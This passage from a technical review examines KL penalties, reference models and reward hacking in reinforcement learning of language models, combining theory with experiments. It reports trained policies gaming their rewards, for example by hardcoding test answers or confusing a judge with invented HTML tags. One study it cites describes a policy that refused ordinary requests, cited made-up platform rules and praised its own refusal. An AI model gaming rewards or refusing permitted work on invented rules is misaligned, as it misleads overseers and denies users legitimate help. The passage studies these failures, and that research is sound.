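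k2 was not in the comparison. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that it was the only one of the three estimators to give stable, effective learning in diffusion language models, which do not write text strictly from left to right. That method computes one log-ratio for a whole response. This makes k3's exponential dangerous, since a log-ratio of −20 gives a k2 of 200 and a k3 of about 485 million. For ordinary models with token-by-token estimates, the evidence favours k1 in the reward, with k3 in the loss as a usable approximation while the policy stays close to the reference model.

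### Setting the coefficient

The effect of the coefficient $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward changes the optimal policy in the same way as halving $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that its scores on the reference model's text had a standard deviation of 1. They used fixed coefficients of 0.1 and 0.03 for their two summarisation tasks.

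GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards but does not rescale the penalty. Measured in units of reward, the effective coefficient is therefore $\beta$ times that standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is $0.5\beta$ when half the responses in a group succeed and $0.24\beta$ when one response in sixteen succeeds. If all the responses get the same reward, the advantages are zero and only the penalty contributes to the gradient.

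The penalty also grows with the length of the response, because the divergence adds up over tokens. A divergence of 0.02 nats per token comes to about 0.5 nats in a 24-token story continuation and 100 nats in a 5,000-token chain of reasoning. With a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty on the chain of reasoning would be 10 points of reward, far more than the reward for a correct answer. With a coefficient of 0.001, it would be 0.1 points.

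Developers therefore usually find a value for the coefficient by trial. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that human ratings were poor at coefficients of 0 and 2 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, also found that increasing the coefficient in reasoning training did not consistently improve or worsen performance.

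An adaptive coefficient aims for a chosen divergence instead. Ziegler and colleagues introduced one because runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. After each batch they computed

$$e=\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_{\text{KL}}-D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta\,(1+0.1\,e).$$

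If the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9, the relative error is 0.5. The formula caps this at 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. Doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 batches, whereas PPO's adaptive penalty on each update can double its coefficient at once.

Ziegler and colleagues used divergence targets of 6 nats for the descriptive style and 10 for the cheerful one. Because these are targets rather than caps, the rule lowers $\beta$ when the divergence is too low, which lets the policy move further from the reference model whether or not the extra distance is useful.

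An alternative to a penalty is to stop training when the KL divergence from the reference model reaches a threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with early stopping. Both methods limit how far the policy moves from the reference model, but a penalty also discourages changes that increase the divergence without increasing reward.

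### Moving the reference

A fixed reference model becomes less suitable as the policy improves. According to He and colleagues, the penalty can grow until it dominates the loss and the policy almost stops learning. They also note that, among good outputs, the penalty favours those the reference model was already more likely to produce. If two images get the same score but one was far less likely at the start, it remains far less likely at the optimum.

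Their remedy is to replace the reference model periodically with a recent copy of the policy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training did this every 400 updates. ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA method for unusually long training runs, also resets the optimiser's stored averages when it resets the reference model.

The formula for the optimum shows how much a reset gives away. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, every stage multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. After $n$ stages the policy is

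$$\pi_n(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{n\,r(y)/\beta},$$

which is the optimum for a coefficient of $\beta/n$ and the original reference model. With a coefficient of 1, the two responses one point apart reach odds of 2.7 to 1 after the first stage, 7.4 to 1 after the second and 22,000 to 1 after the tenth. In Bayesian terms, each reset counts the same evidence again. Resets therefore limit the speed of the drift but not the total, unless training stops.

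*EMA Policy Gradient* makes the reference change gradually by setting it to an exponential moving average of the policy. Because the average lags behind the policy, the penalty restrains fast movement more than slow movement. As with resets, the reference eventually follows the policy, however far the policy moves.

Another option is to penalise fewer samples. He et al. apply the penalty to only about 10% of each batch. They choose images that the training reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do, because they expect those scores to be the least reliable. The policy can then move freely where the reward models agree, but the penalty gives no protection where they share a mistake.

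### Training without the penalty

DAPO dropped the reference penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Zhang and colleagues gave the same reason for leaving it out of most of their experiments on importance ratios. Removing it also saves memory and computation, because the trainer no longer has to store the reference model or run it on every response.

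Some of the penalty's original purposes also matter less when training on reasoning tasks. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep their policy's outputs within the range that a learned reward model could score accurately. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one may have other flaws, but it does not become less accurate just because the writing style changes.

A weak penalty for departing from the reference model can still allow a large improvement in reasoning. Going from 1% to 100% accuracy requires a divergence of only 4.6 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.0046 points at a coefficient of 0.001. The penalty becomes a serious obstacle only if the coefficient is much larger or if learning changes thousands of tokens per response, as it may when a model starts to write much longer solutions.

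There is little direct evidence that removing the penalty helps. DAPO removed it and scored far better than GRPO, but it also changed several other things. Lian trained on the Countdown puzzle, tested on general reasoning problems, and got the best overall results from a version of DAPO, but the methods also differed in their clipping bounds and in how they averaged over tokens. Shah and colleagues provide cleaner evidence. They changed only the penalty coefficient and found that accuracy rose as they lowered it. This supports a weak penalty but does not show that a coefficient of zero is best.

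The evidence for keeping a penalty is stronger when the data are old. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown with samplers that lagged well behind the trainer. Training was unstable without a penalty, but either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised it with a coefficient of only 0.005. They found the same with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. They also cite work by Bartoldson and colleagues in which regularly resetting the reference model made up for the performance lost to the penalty.

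In Zhang and colleagues' runs with one update per batch, however, a weak penalty did not prevent the collapse described earlier. They suggest that limiting the average divergence does not stop especially damaging individual updates. Even so, they expect methods that rely on KL regularisation to suit very old data better than their own likelihood gate.

Developers who train against a learned model of human preferences commonly keep the penalty, while many who train on checkable answers omit it or make it very small. For reasoning tasks, a sensible default is to start with a weak penalty or none, and to add or strengthen one if the sampler lags far behind the model being trained or training becomes unstable. Long runs that keep the penalty will probably also need to reset the reference model from time to time.

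## Why a limit on drift cannot validate the reward

Neither PPO clipping nor the reference-model penalty uses any information about what the designers want. A policy can therefore stay within its clipping range and close to its reference model without learning the right thing.

### One run, two aims

Suppose two companies train the same model to write programs, with the same prompts, settings and random seeds. Both use a proxy reward of 1 if a program passes ten tests and 0 otherwise. The first company only needs programs that handle those ten inputs, while the second needs programs that handle any input. In both runs, the policy learns to write programs that store the ten expected answers and print them.

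Both runs produce identical samples, advantages, probability ratios, clipping decisions and KL divergences, even though only the first company gets what it wanted.

Let $r(y)$ be the proxy reward for a response $y$ and $u(y)$ its intended value. Training depends on the starting parameters, the prompts, $r$, the settings and a random seed, but not on $u$. Suppose two companies do identical training runs but have different intended values $u$, and $r$ is a good proxy for only one of them. Their training logs are the same, so any test that uses only the log must give the same result for both companies and be wrong about one. Measuring drift more accurately doesn't help, because even the exact KL divergence would be the same in both runs.

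The improvement bounds behind trust regions, including those of Qi and colleagues, have the same limitation, because they hold for any reward function.

A sudden rise in KL divergence and proxy reward is still a good reason to read some responses, since the policy may have found an exploit. But it may also have found a better way to solve the problem, and the designers can't tell which from the log alone.

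Designers choose a proxy because they expect it to measure the intended outcome, and they may have good reason to. One could therefore object that the two companies are an artificial case. But any evidence for the designers' expectation comes from how they built and tested the reward, not from how little the policy moved.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) write the true reward as the proxy reward plus an unknown correction. The same training log is compatible with every possible correction. To estimate the right one, they collect human preferences between the behaviour of the trained policy and a reference policy, which add information about the true reward.

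Tightening the limit doesn't remove the problem either. A proxy is unhackable over a set of policies if no switch between them raises the proxy reward while lowering the intended value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues about sets that contain an open set, meaning some policy and all sufficiently small changes to it. Over such a set, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the intended reward does. The policies within a KL limit normally include an open set, however tight the limit is. So if a non-trivial proxy ranks these policies differently from the intended reward, some switch within the limit raises the proxy reward and lowers the intended value, though the theorem doesn't show that training will make that switch.

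### A penalty that works and a policy that gets worse

Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways. An honest answer has probability 0.90 under the reference model and a proxy reward of 0.5. An exploit has probability 0.01 and reward 1, and a poor answer has probability 0.09 and reward 0. The intended value is 1 for the honest answer and 0 for the other two.

The optimal policy under a reference penalty multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. With a coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, the honest answer gets a weight of $0.90e^5 = 133.6$, the exploit $0.01e^{10} = 220.3$ and the poor answer 0.09. The exploit's probability is therefore 62%.

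| Coefficient | Exploit probability | Proxy reward | Intended value | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.0% | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.034 |
| 0.2 | 11.8% | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 62.2% | 0.81 | 0.38 | 2.24 |

As the coefficient decreases, optimising the proxy helps at first, because the poor answer loses more probability than the exploit gains. The intended value peaks at a coefficient of about 0.46 and then falls. The proxy reward and the KL divergence rise throughout, so neither shows where the peak is. In every row, the policy is the true optimum for its coefficient, so the penalty is working as designed.

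Now suppose the rare response is an unusually good solution and the only one with intended value. The probabilities, proxy rewards and divergences in the table stay the same, but the intended value rises from 0.01 in the reference model to 0.62 at a coefficient of 0.1.

He and colleagues trace reward hacking to pairs of outputs that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, such as the exploit and the honest answer here. Identifying these pairs requires evidence of quality beyond the proxy's own scores, so their selective penalty uses two additional reward models.

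A policy that always used the exploit would be only $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, from the reference model. A policy that always solved a problem the reference model solves 1% of the time would be equally far away, so a limit that allows this kind of learning also allows this kind of exploit. Over a response of 1,000 tokens, that distance averages 0.0046 nats per token.

### What a small divergence guarantees

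A limit on KL divergence does guarantee something about the intended outcome, even if nobody measures it. If $u$ lies between 0 and 1, moving some amount of probability between responses can change the average of $u$ by no more than that amount. Pinsker's inequality then gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u]\big|\;\le\;\text{TV}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

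where TV is the total variation between the two policies' distributions over whole responses.

At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the average outcome can change by at most 0.1. At 0.5 nats the bound is 0.5, and from 2 nats it is 1 or more, which rules out no possible change. In the three-answer example, the bound is 0.07 at a coefficient of 1, where the actual change is 0.03, but it is too loose to be useful at a coefficient of 0.1.

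The guarantee doesn't depend on the proxy, and it covers any outcome scored from 0 to 1, but it limits improvement just as much as harm. If a model gets 30% of problems right, no policy within 0.02 nats of it can get more than 40% right. Developers who want large gains therefore have to allow so much divergence that the guarantee offers little protection.

The divergence must also cover the whole response and the whole of training, since small changes per token or per update can accumulate.

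Rare failures need a closer look, because a small change in an average can hide a large relative increase in something rare. The smallest KL divergence that raises an event's probability from $p$ to $q$ is

$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

By this formula, a limit of 0.02 nats allows the probability of a failure to rise from one in a million to 0.29%, and a limit of 2 nats allows it to rise to 18%. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues point out that one-in-a-million failures already matter when a model answers billions of queries. Over a billion queries, the rise to 0.29% would mean almost 3 million failures instead of about 1,000.

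### Rewards with extreme errors

A learned reward model may give scores with no fixed upper limit, which makes another kind of failure possible. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as $r = u + \eta$, where $\eta$ is the error. Its results depend on how often extreme values occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$.

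If the reference model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof raises the total probability of responses that score above some threshold $t$ to $c/t$, so these responses contribute at least $c$ to the average, however high the threshold is.

Suppose the probability of a score above $x$ is $1/x^3$, and let $c = 10$. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy raises the probability of a score above the threshold from one in a billion to 1%, which takes a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With a threshold of 1 million, it raises the probability from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$, which takes only 0.0003 nats. The average reward rises by at least 10 in both cases. If the probability of a score above $x$ were $e^{-x}$ instead, the distribution would not be heavy-tailed, and reaching the same probabilities at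 the same thresholds would take about 10 nats in each case.

The policy with the higher threshold differs from the reference model in only about one response in 100,000, so the average intended value hardly changes unless that value is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after the principle that a measure stops being useful once people start to optimise it. "Catastrophic" is a little too strong, because the policy in the theorem is about as good as the reference model.

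The theorem also doesn't show that training would find such a policy. A sampler would almost never produce a response with a probability of $10^{-18}$, although training might approach one through a series of less extreme responses. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how training proceeds.

They also prove a more encouraging theorem. If the error and the intended value are independent and neither is heavy-tailed, weakening the penalty raises the average intended value, without limit if $u$ has no maximum. The formula for the optimal policy shows why. Its weight splits into two factors:

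$$e^{r/\beta}=e^{u/\beta}\,e^{\eta/\beta}.$$

If the error is independent of the intended value, the second factor has the same average at every level of $u$, so it cancels. The policy then improves just as it would with a perfect reward.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. The errors in the three-answer example are −0.5 for the honest answer, 1 for the exploit and 0 for the poor answer. These errors are bounded, so they can't be heavy-tailed, but the largest is for the exploit, which is a worthless response.

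Raising the proxy score can stop improving intended value even when the proxy's error averages zero at every level of intended value. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, intended value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy adds a normal error with a larger standard deviation, but only to responses with an intended value between −1 and 1. Almost all the highest scores then belong to responses in that range with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the average intended value of these high-scoring responses approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. It should approach 1, because responses near the top of the range need smaller errors to reach the threshold, but it still stops growing.

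The researchers looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores were roughly normal for most of the text they tried, with one ambiguous result. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring string in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

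This suggests that heavy tails were not a problem for these models, although the researchers measured the scores rather than the errors. Heavy tails can't occur when the reward is always 0 or 1, as it often is in reasoning tasks. For most current training, a correlation between high error and low value seems more serious.

### When the proxy is accurate near the reference model

The usual argument for a reference penalty is that a reward model built from an initial policy's samples should remain accurate while the trained policy stays close to that initial policy (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

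*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this argument into a theorem. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $\kappa$ over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. The paper defines reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy.

This can happen even when the correlation is high. In the three-answer example, the correlation is 0.78 under the reference model, but the policy at a coefficient of 0.1 has less than half the reference model's intended value.

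For a single response to a prompt, the theorem is

$$\frac{\Delta u}{\sigma_u}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{\Delta r}{\sigma_r}-\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

$\Delta u$ and $\Delta r$ are the changes in average intended value and proxy reward, and $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_r$ are the standard deviations of intended value and proxy reward under the reference model. $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, which equals the average of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over samples from the policy, minus 1.

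The proof splits the proxy reward into a part that follows the intended value and a remainder. When the policy moves by $\chi^2$, the remainder can change the proxy reward by at most the square-root term, so any further gain must come from the intended value.

In the example, the bound is close to the actual change in intended value. At a coefficient of 0.5, it guarantees a rise of at least 0.030, and the actual rise is 0.037. At a coefficient of 0.1, it allows a fall of up to 0.58, and the actual fall is 0.52.

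Chi-squared divergence increases much more sharply than KL divergence when a policy favors responses that were rare in the reference model. A policy that always uses the exploit with 1% probability under the reference model has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 99. For a one-in-a-million exploit, the values are 13.8 nats and 999,999.

This theorem comes closest to turning a limit on drift into evidence about the true reward, but it also requires the correlation $\kappa$, which the training log doesn't contain. Designers have to estimate $\kappa$ by judging the intended value of samples from the reference model, and a small sample can badly mislead them.

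If graders check 100 responses in the example, there is a 37% chance that none of them is the exploit. In that case, the sample contains only honest and poor answers, for which the proxy reward and the intended value match perfectly. The estimated correlation is then 1, and the formula gives a penalty of zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for limiting how far a policy's occupancy measure moves from that of the reference policy. An occupancy measure describes how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. A reference penalty usually compares only the actions that the two policies would choose in the same situation.

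The difference matters in long tasks. Suppose a reference policy steps left or right with equal probability, and training raises the probability of a right step to 0.55. The KL divergence is only 0.005 nats per step. But after 1,000 steps, the new policy is on average 100 steps to the right of its starting point, more than three standard deviations from the reference policy's average position.

Laidlaw and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulator of insulin treatment, where the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step could let glucose move far outside the healthy range. The median true reward, in thousands, was −72.6 for the reference policy and −599 for training without a penalty. Penalizing KL divergence between action distributions gave −73.4, and penalizing chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures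 gave −47.6, each with its best coefficient.

These results support penalising occupancy in tasks with many steps. However, the researchers used the true reward to choose the best coefficients, and designers normally can't measure it so easily. For a language model that writes one response to a prompt, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy. In their test of that case, chi-squared divergence scored 16.94, only slightly better than KL divergence at 16.81, while the reference model scored 16.37.

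### When the reference model is an imitation

The reference model is meant to represent behaviour that the designers trust, but it is usually trained to predict human text and only approximates the behaviour of the people who wrote it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping a policy close to this model may not keep it close to those people's behaviour.

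Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The KL divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual training standard. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes the action they never take. Reinforcement learning can then make the action certain with the same KL penalty as for the 1% exploit.

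Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. When something happens for the first time, one explanation of people's past behaviour predicts that they will carry on as before. Another makes the same predictions up to this event, but predicts that people will then pursue the reward as effectively as possible. Both fit the data equally well, so the imitator can give the first more weight only because its program is shorter.

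A program that is 20 bits longer starts with about $2^{-20}$ of the weight. A policy that follows that program from then on therefore needs a total divergence of only about $20\log 2$, or 14 nats, however long it continues. The theorem generalises this to show that, after a new event, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward within a KL limit that depends on how hard the event and the reward function are to describe, and not on how carefully the people behaved.

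More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow. But the theorem doesn't show that the necessary divergence is small in practice. If the extra program needed 1,000 bits, the same calculation would give about 690 nats, which a strict limit would exclude. Real language models also resemble the ideal imitator only roughly.

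An experiment by Cohen and colleagues with Mixtral, an open language model, gives some practical support. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and an unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. Mixtral was also the reference model. A sentiment classifier scored the student's replies from 0 to 1. The policy was built so that it could not exceed a limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

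The policy learned to leave the teacher's lines empty. The student then often gave an empty reply, which the classifier scored as a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty lines. After those, Mixtral assigned high probability to more empty lines, so they added very little divergence. GPT-3.5 rated the reference model's conversations better than the policy's in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20 nats.

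Longer conversations with the same total limit had a lower divergence per token than shorter ones, but silence was about as common at 10 nats and more common at 20. A policy can therefore change its strategy completely even when its average divergence per token is low. This evidence comes from only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one because it earned too little reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It considers several plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns to it. If three models assign probabilities of 0.02, 0.001 and 0 to an action, the imitator gives it 0. The imitator's action probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks for help.

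If one of the plausible models is correct, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do, so any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the people. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large language models.

### What a good reference model adds

The best argument for a reference penalty is that a good reference model contains a lot of information about acceptable behaviour. Korbak and colleagues describe the reference model as a prior, and a good prior can outweigh a misleading reward.

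Suppose the reference model in the three-answer example gave the exploit a probability of $10^{-10}$ instead of 0.01, and the poor answer gained the difference. At a coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy would use the exploit less than twice in 100 million responses, and the policy's intended value would be above 0.99. At a coefficient of 0.02, the optimal policy would be eight times as likely to use the exploit as to give the honest answer, but training would probably never sample the exploit.

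The protection therefore depends on how rare each exploit is in the reference model and how much proxy reward it earns, neither of which is measured by the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. If the reference model already flatters users, a policy that hasn't drifted from it will flatter them just as much. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that KL penalties can work well with a sufficiently good reference policy, but they developed their own method for cases where designers don't have such a policy.

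Designers can test the reference model by grading its responses, but the protection this establishes grows slowly with the number graded. If 1,000 responses contain no exploits, the true rate is probably below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If so, a policy that always used exploits would be at least 5.8 nats from the reference model. Raising this to 10 nats would take about 66,000 graded responses with no exploits. Even that would cover only exploits that the graders can recognise, on prompts like the ones they sampled.

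The test also applies only to the model the graders checked. If training later replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, designers need to test that copy too, because it has already learned from the proxy reward.

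## Experiments with flawed rewards

An experiment on reward hacking has to measure the intended outcome as well as the proxy reward. People can grade the outcome, but following whole training runs takes a huge number of judgments, so researchers often use a stronger model as the grader instead.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with PPO, mostly without a reference penalty, and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

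The proxy reward kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The initial policy scores 0. The constant $\alpha$ describes how much the policy gains from early movement, and $\beta$ describes how quickly further movement becomes harmful. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient.) The formula does not hold very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

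The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. It returns to its starting level at $e$ times this distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large as at the peak. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4 nats and returns to 0 at 55 nats.

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which does not change the policy's parameters. It draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, which corresponds to a KL divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With this method, the gold score followed $d(\alpha-\beta d)$. The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. These predictions are much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

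PPO required far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The same number of nats can therefore reflect different amounts of optimisation, and a distance that is safe for one method may be unsafe for another.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data for the proxy also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the smaller policy and gained less from training, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

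The main weakness of this design is that the gold model is also a reward model. It has the same architecture as the proxies and may share some of their mistakes, in which case real human ratings would fall sooner than the gold score. The experiment also cannot detect responses that the gold model overrates. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to find adversarial strategies, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable ones.

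### Adding a penalty

Gao and colleagues then varied the reference penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence from the starting policy, penalised policies had a higher proxy reward, but the penalty did not measurably change the gold score. It only made the gold score level off earlier, which had the same effect on that score as stopping training early.

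The higher proxy reward is expected, since a penalty discourages policy changes that earn no reward. But the gold score improves only if the extra reward reflects better responses, and in this experiment the extra reward apparently did not.

The researchers cautioned that the result might depend heavily on their settings. They also noted that PPO's limit on each update slows the policy's drift from its starting point. They did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

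Updating the reward model should do more than a penalty, because it adds information about the truth. Suppose developers train a new reward model on fresh labels at $k$ evenly spaced points along the way. If each stage follows the original curve and the distances $d$ add up, the final gold score is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

With $k=4$, the peak is four times as far away in $d$ and four times as high. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for large enough $k$. Still, it shows how fresh labels differ from resetting the reference model, since resetting lets the policy move further without making the reward more accurate.

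### A policy that fooled the gold judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with more recent models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The researchers used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then used GRPO to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges.

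With the judges that scored immediately, the results resembled Gao and colleagues' curves. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell sharply. A larger training judge raised the peak in the gold judge's scores and delayed their fall, but did not prevent the hacking.

The researchers tested reference penalties with coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and the 14-billion-parameter judge, and reported similar reward hacking at every coefficient. They also wrote that the policies reached high training rewards when the coefficient was above 0.01. This may be a slip in the text, because a stronger penalty should make high rewards harder to reach.

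The penalties may have been too weak. If the scores in a GRPO group have a standard deviation of 1 point, a coefficient of 0.1 subtracts about 0.1 points per nat of divergence from the reference model, so raising the judge's score from 5 to 9 would offset the penalty for 40 nats. The comparison uses coefficients rather than KL divergence, so it shows that these penalties failed but not that every stronger one would.

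Policies trained against the judges that reasoned first also got high scores from the gold judge, and those scores kept rising. But when the researchers inspected 100 examples from the Llama policy, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay about good habits. It consistently claimed that the platform's rules prohibited the request, made up the text of those rules, and added an assessment praising its own refusal.

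The gold judge accepted these refusals even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Gao and colleagues' policies were too weak to find this kind of adversarial strategy.

Testing the judges on a fixed set of responses did little to predict the effects of training against them. The 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately had an agreement of 87.8 out of 100 with the gold judge, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge behind the invented policies had 85.9. Training against them still produced very different policies, because each policy moved to responses unlike those in the test set.

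### When a penalty lowers accuracy

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied a setting small enough that they could compute every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters answered each of 64 multiplication problems with a two-digit string. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one designated wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

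When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training without a penalty reduced reward hacking. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted probability, averaged over problems. Training without a penalty cut this share by 10.4 percentage points, and true accuracy reached 97.8%. With a penalty coefficient of 0.3, the share did not fall, and true accuracy was 82.1%.

The formula for the optimal policy explains the loss, because equally rewarded answers keep their original odds relative to each other. The correct answer and the accepted wrong one both earn 1, so the wrong one keeps its original 12.8% share of accepted answers at the penalised optimum. Even if all the policy's answers passed the verifier, its true accuracy would average only about 87%.

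Training without a penalty does better because the policy uses the same parameters for every problem. If the verifier accepts "37" on one problem and rejects it on the other 63, the updates from those 63 tend to make "37" less likely on all 64. The penalty counteracts this effect.

Sharing can also make hacking worse. When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, GRPO raised that answer's share of the accepted probability by 66 percentage points. A penalty is more attractive in this case because it pulls the policy back toward the base model's share of 12.8%. Li and colleagues point out that the penalty helps only if the base model's mixture of accepted answers is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

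The exact calculations make the mechanism clear, but the results may differ on real tasks. The researchers deliberately taught the base model the wrong answers, and a shared error in this task is always the same string. In a language model, a shared error is more likely to be a general habit, such as writing code that passes only the visible tests.

### When a penalty prevents a collapse

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares a reliable reward with an exploitable one on the same task. Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, a program checked the final answer and its format. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judged whether the response was correct, with the true answer in front of it. The table gives accuracy on test problems:

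| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the program, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and hardly changed the larger model's. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty but rose to 55.5% with one. The unpenalised policies had learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The penalty's benefit for the smaller model is less certain, because results varied by several points between random seeds.

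These runs made one update per batch, so the policies hacked the judge without any old data or oversized probability ratios.

Gradient regularisation, the researchers' own method, penalises the squared length of the reward's gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. This steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change in the policy would greatly change its reward. It is based on the assumption that a very sharp peak is more likely to be an error in the proxy than a real difference in quality. The method had the best accuracy in all four rows, but it would not help if the proxy had a broad peak in the wrong place.

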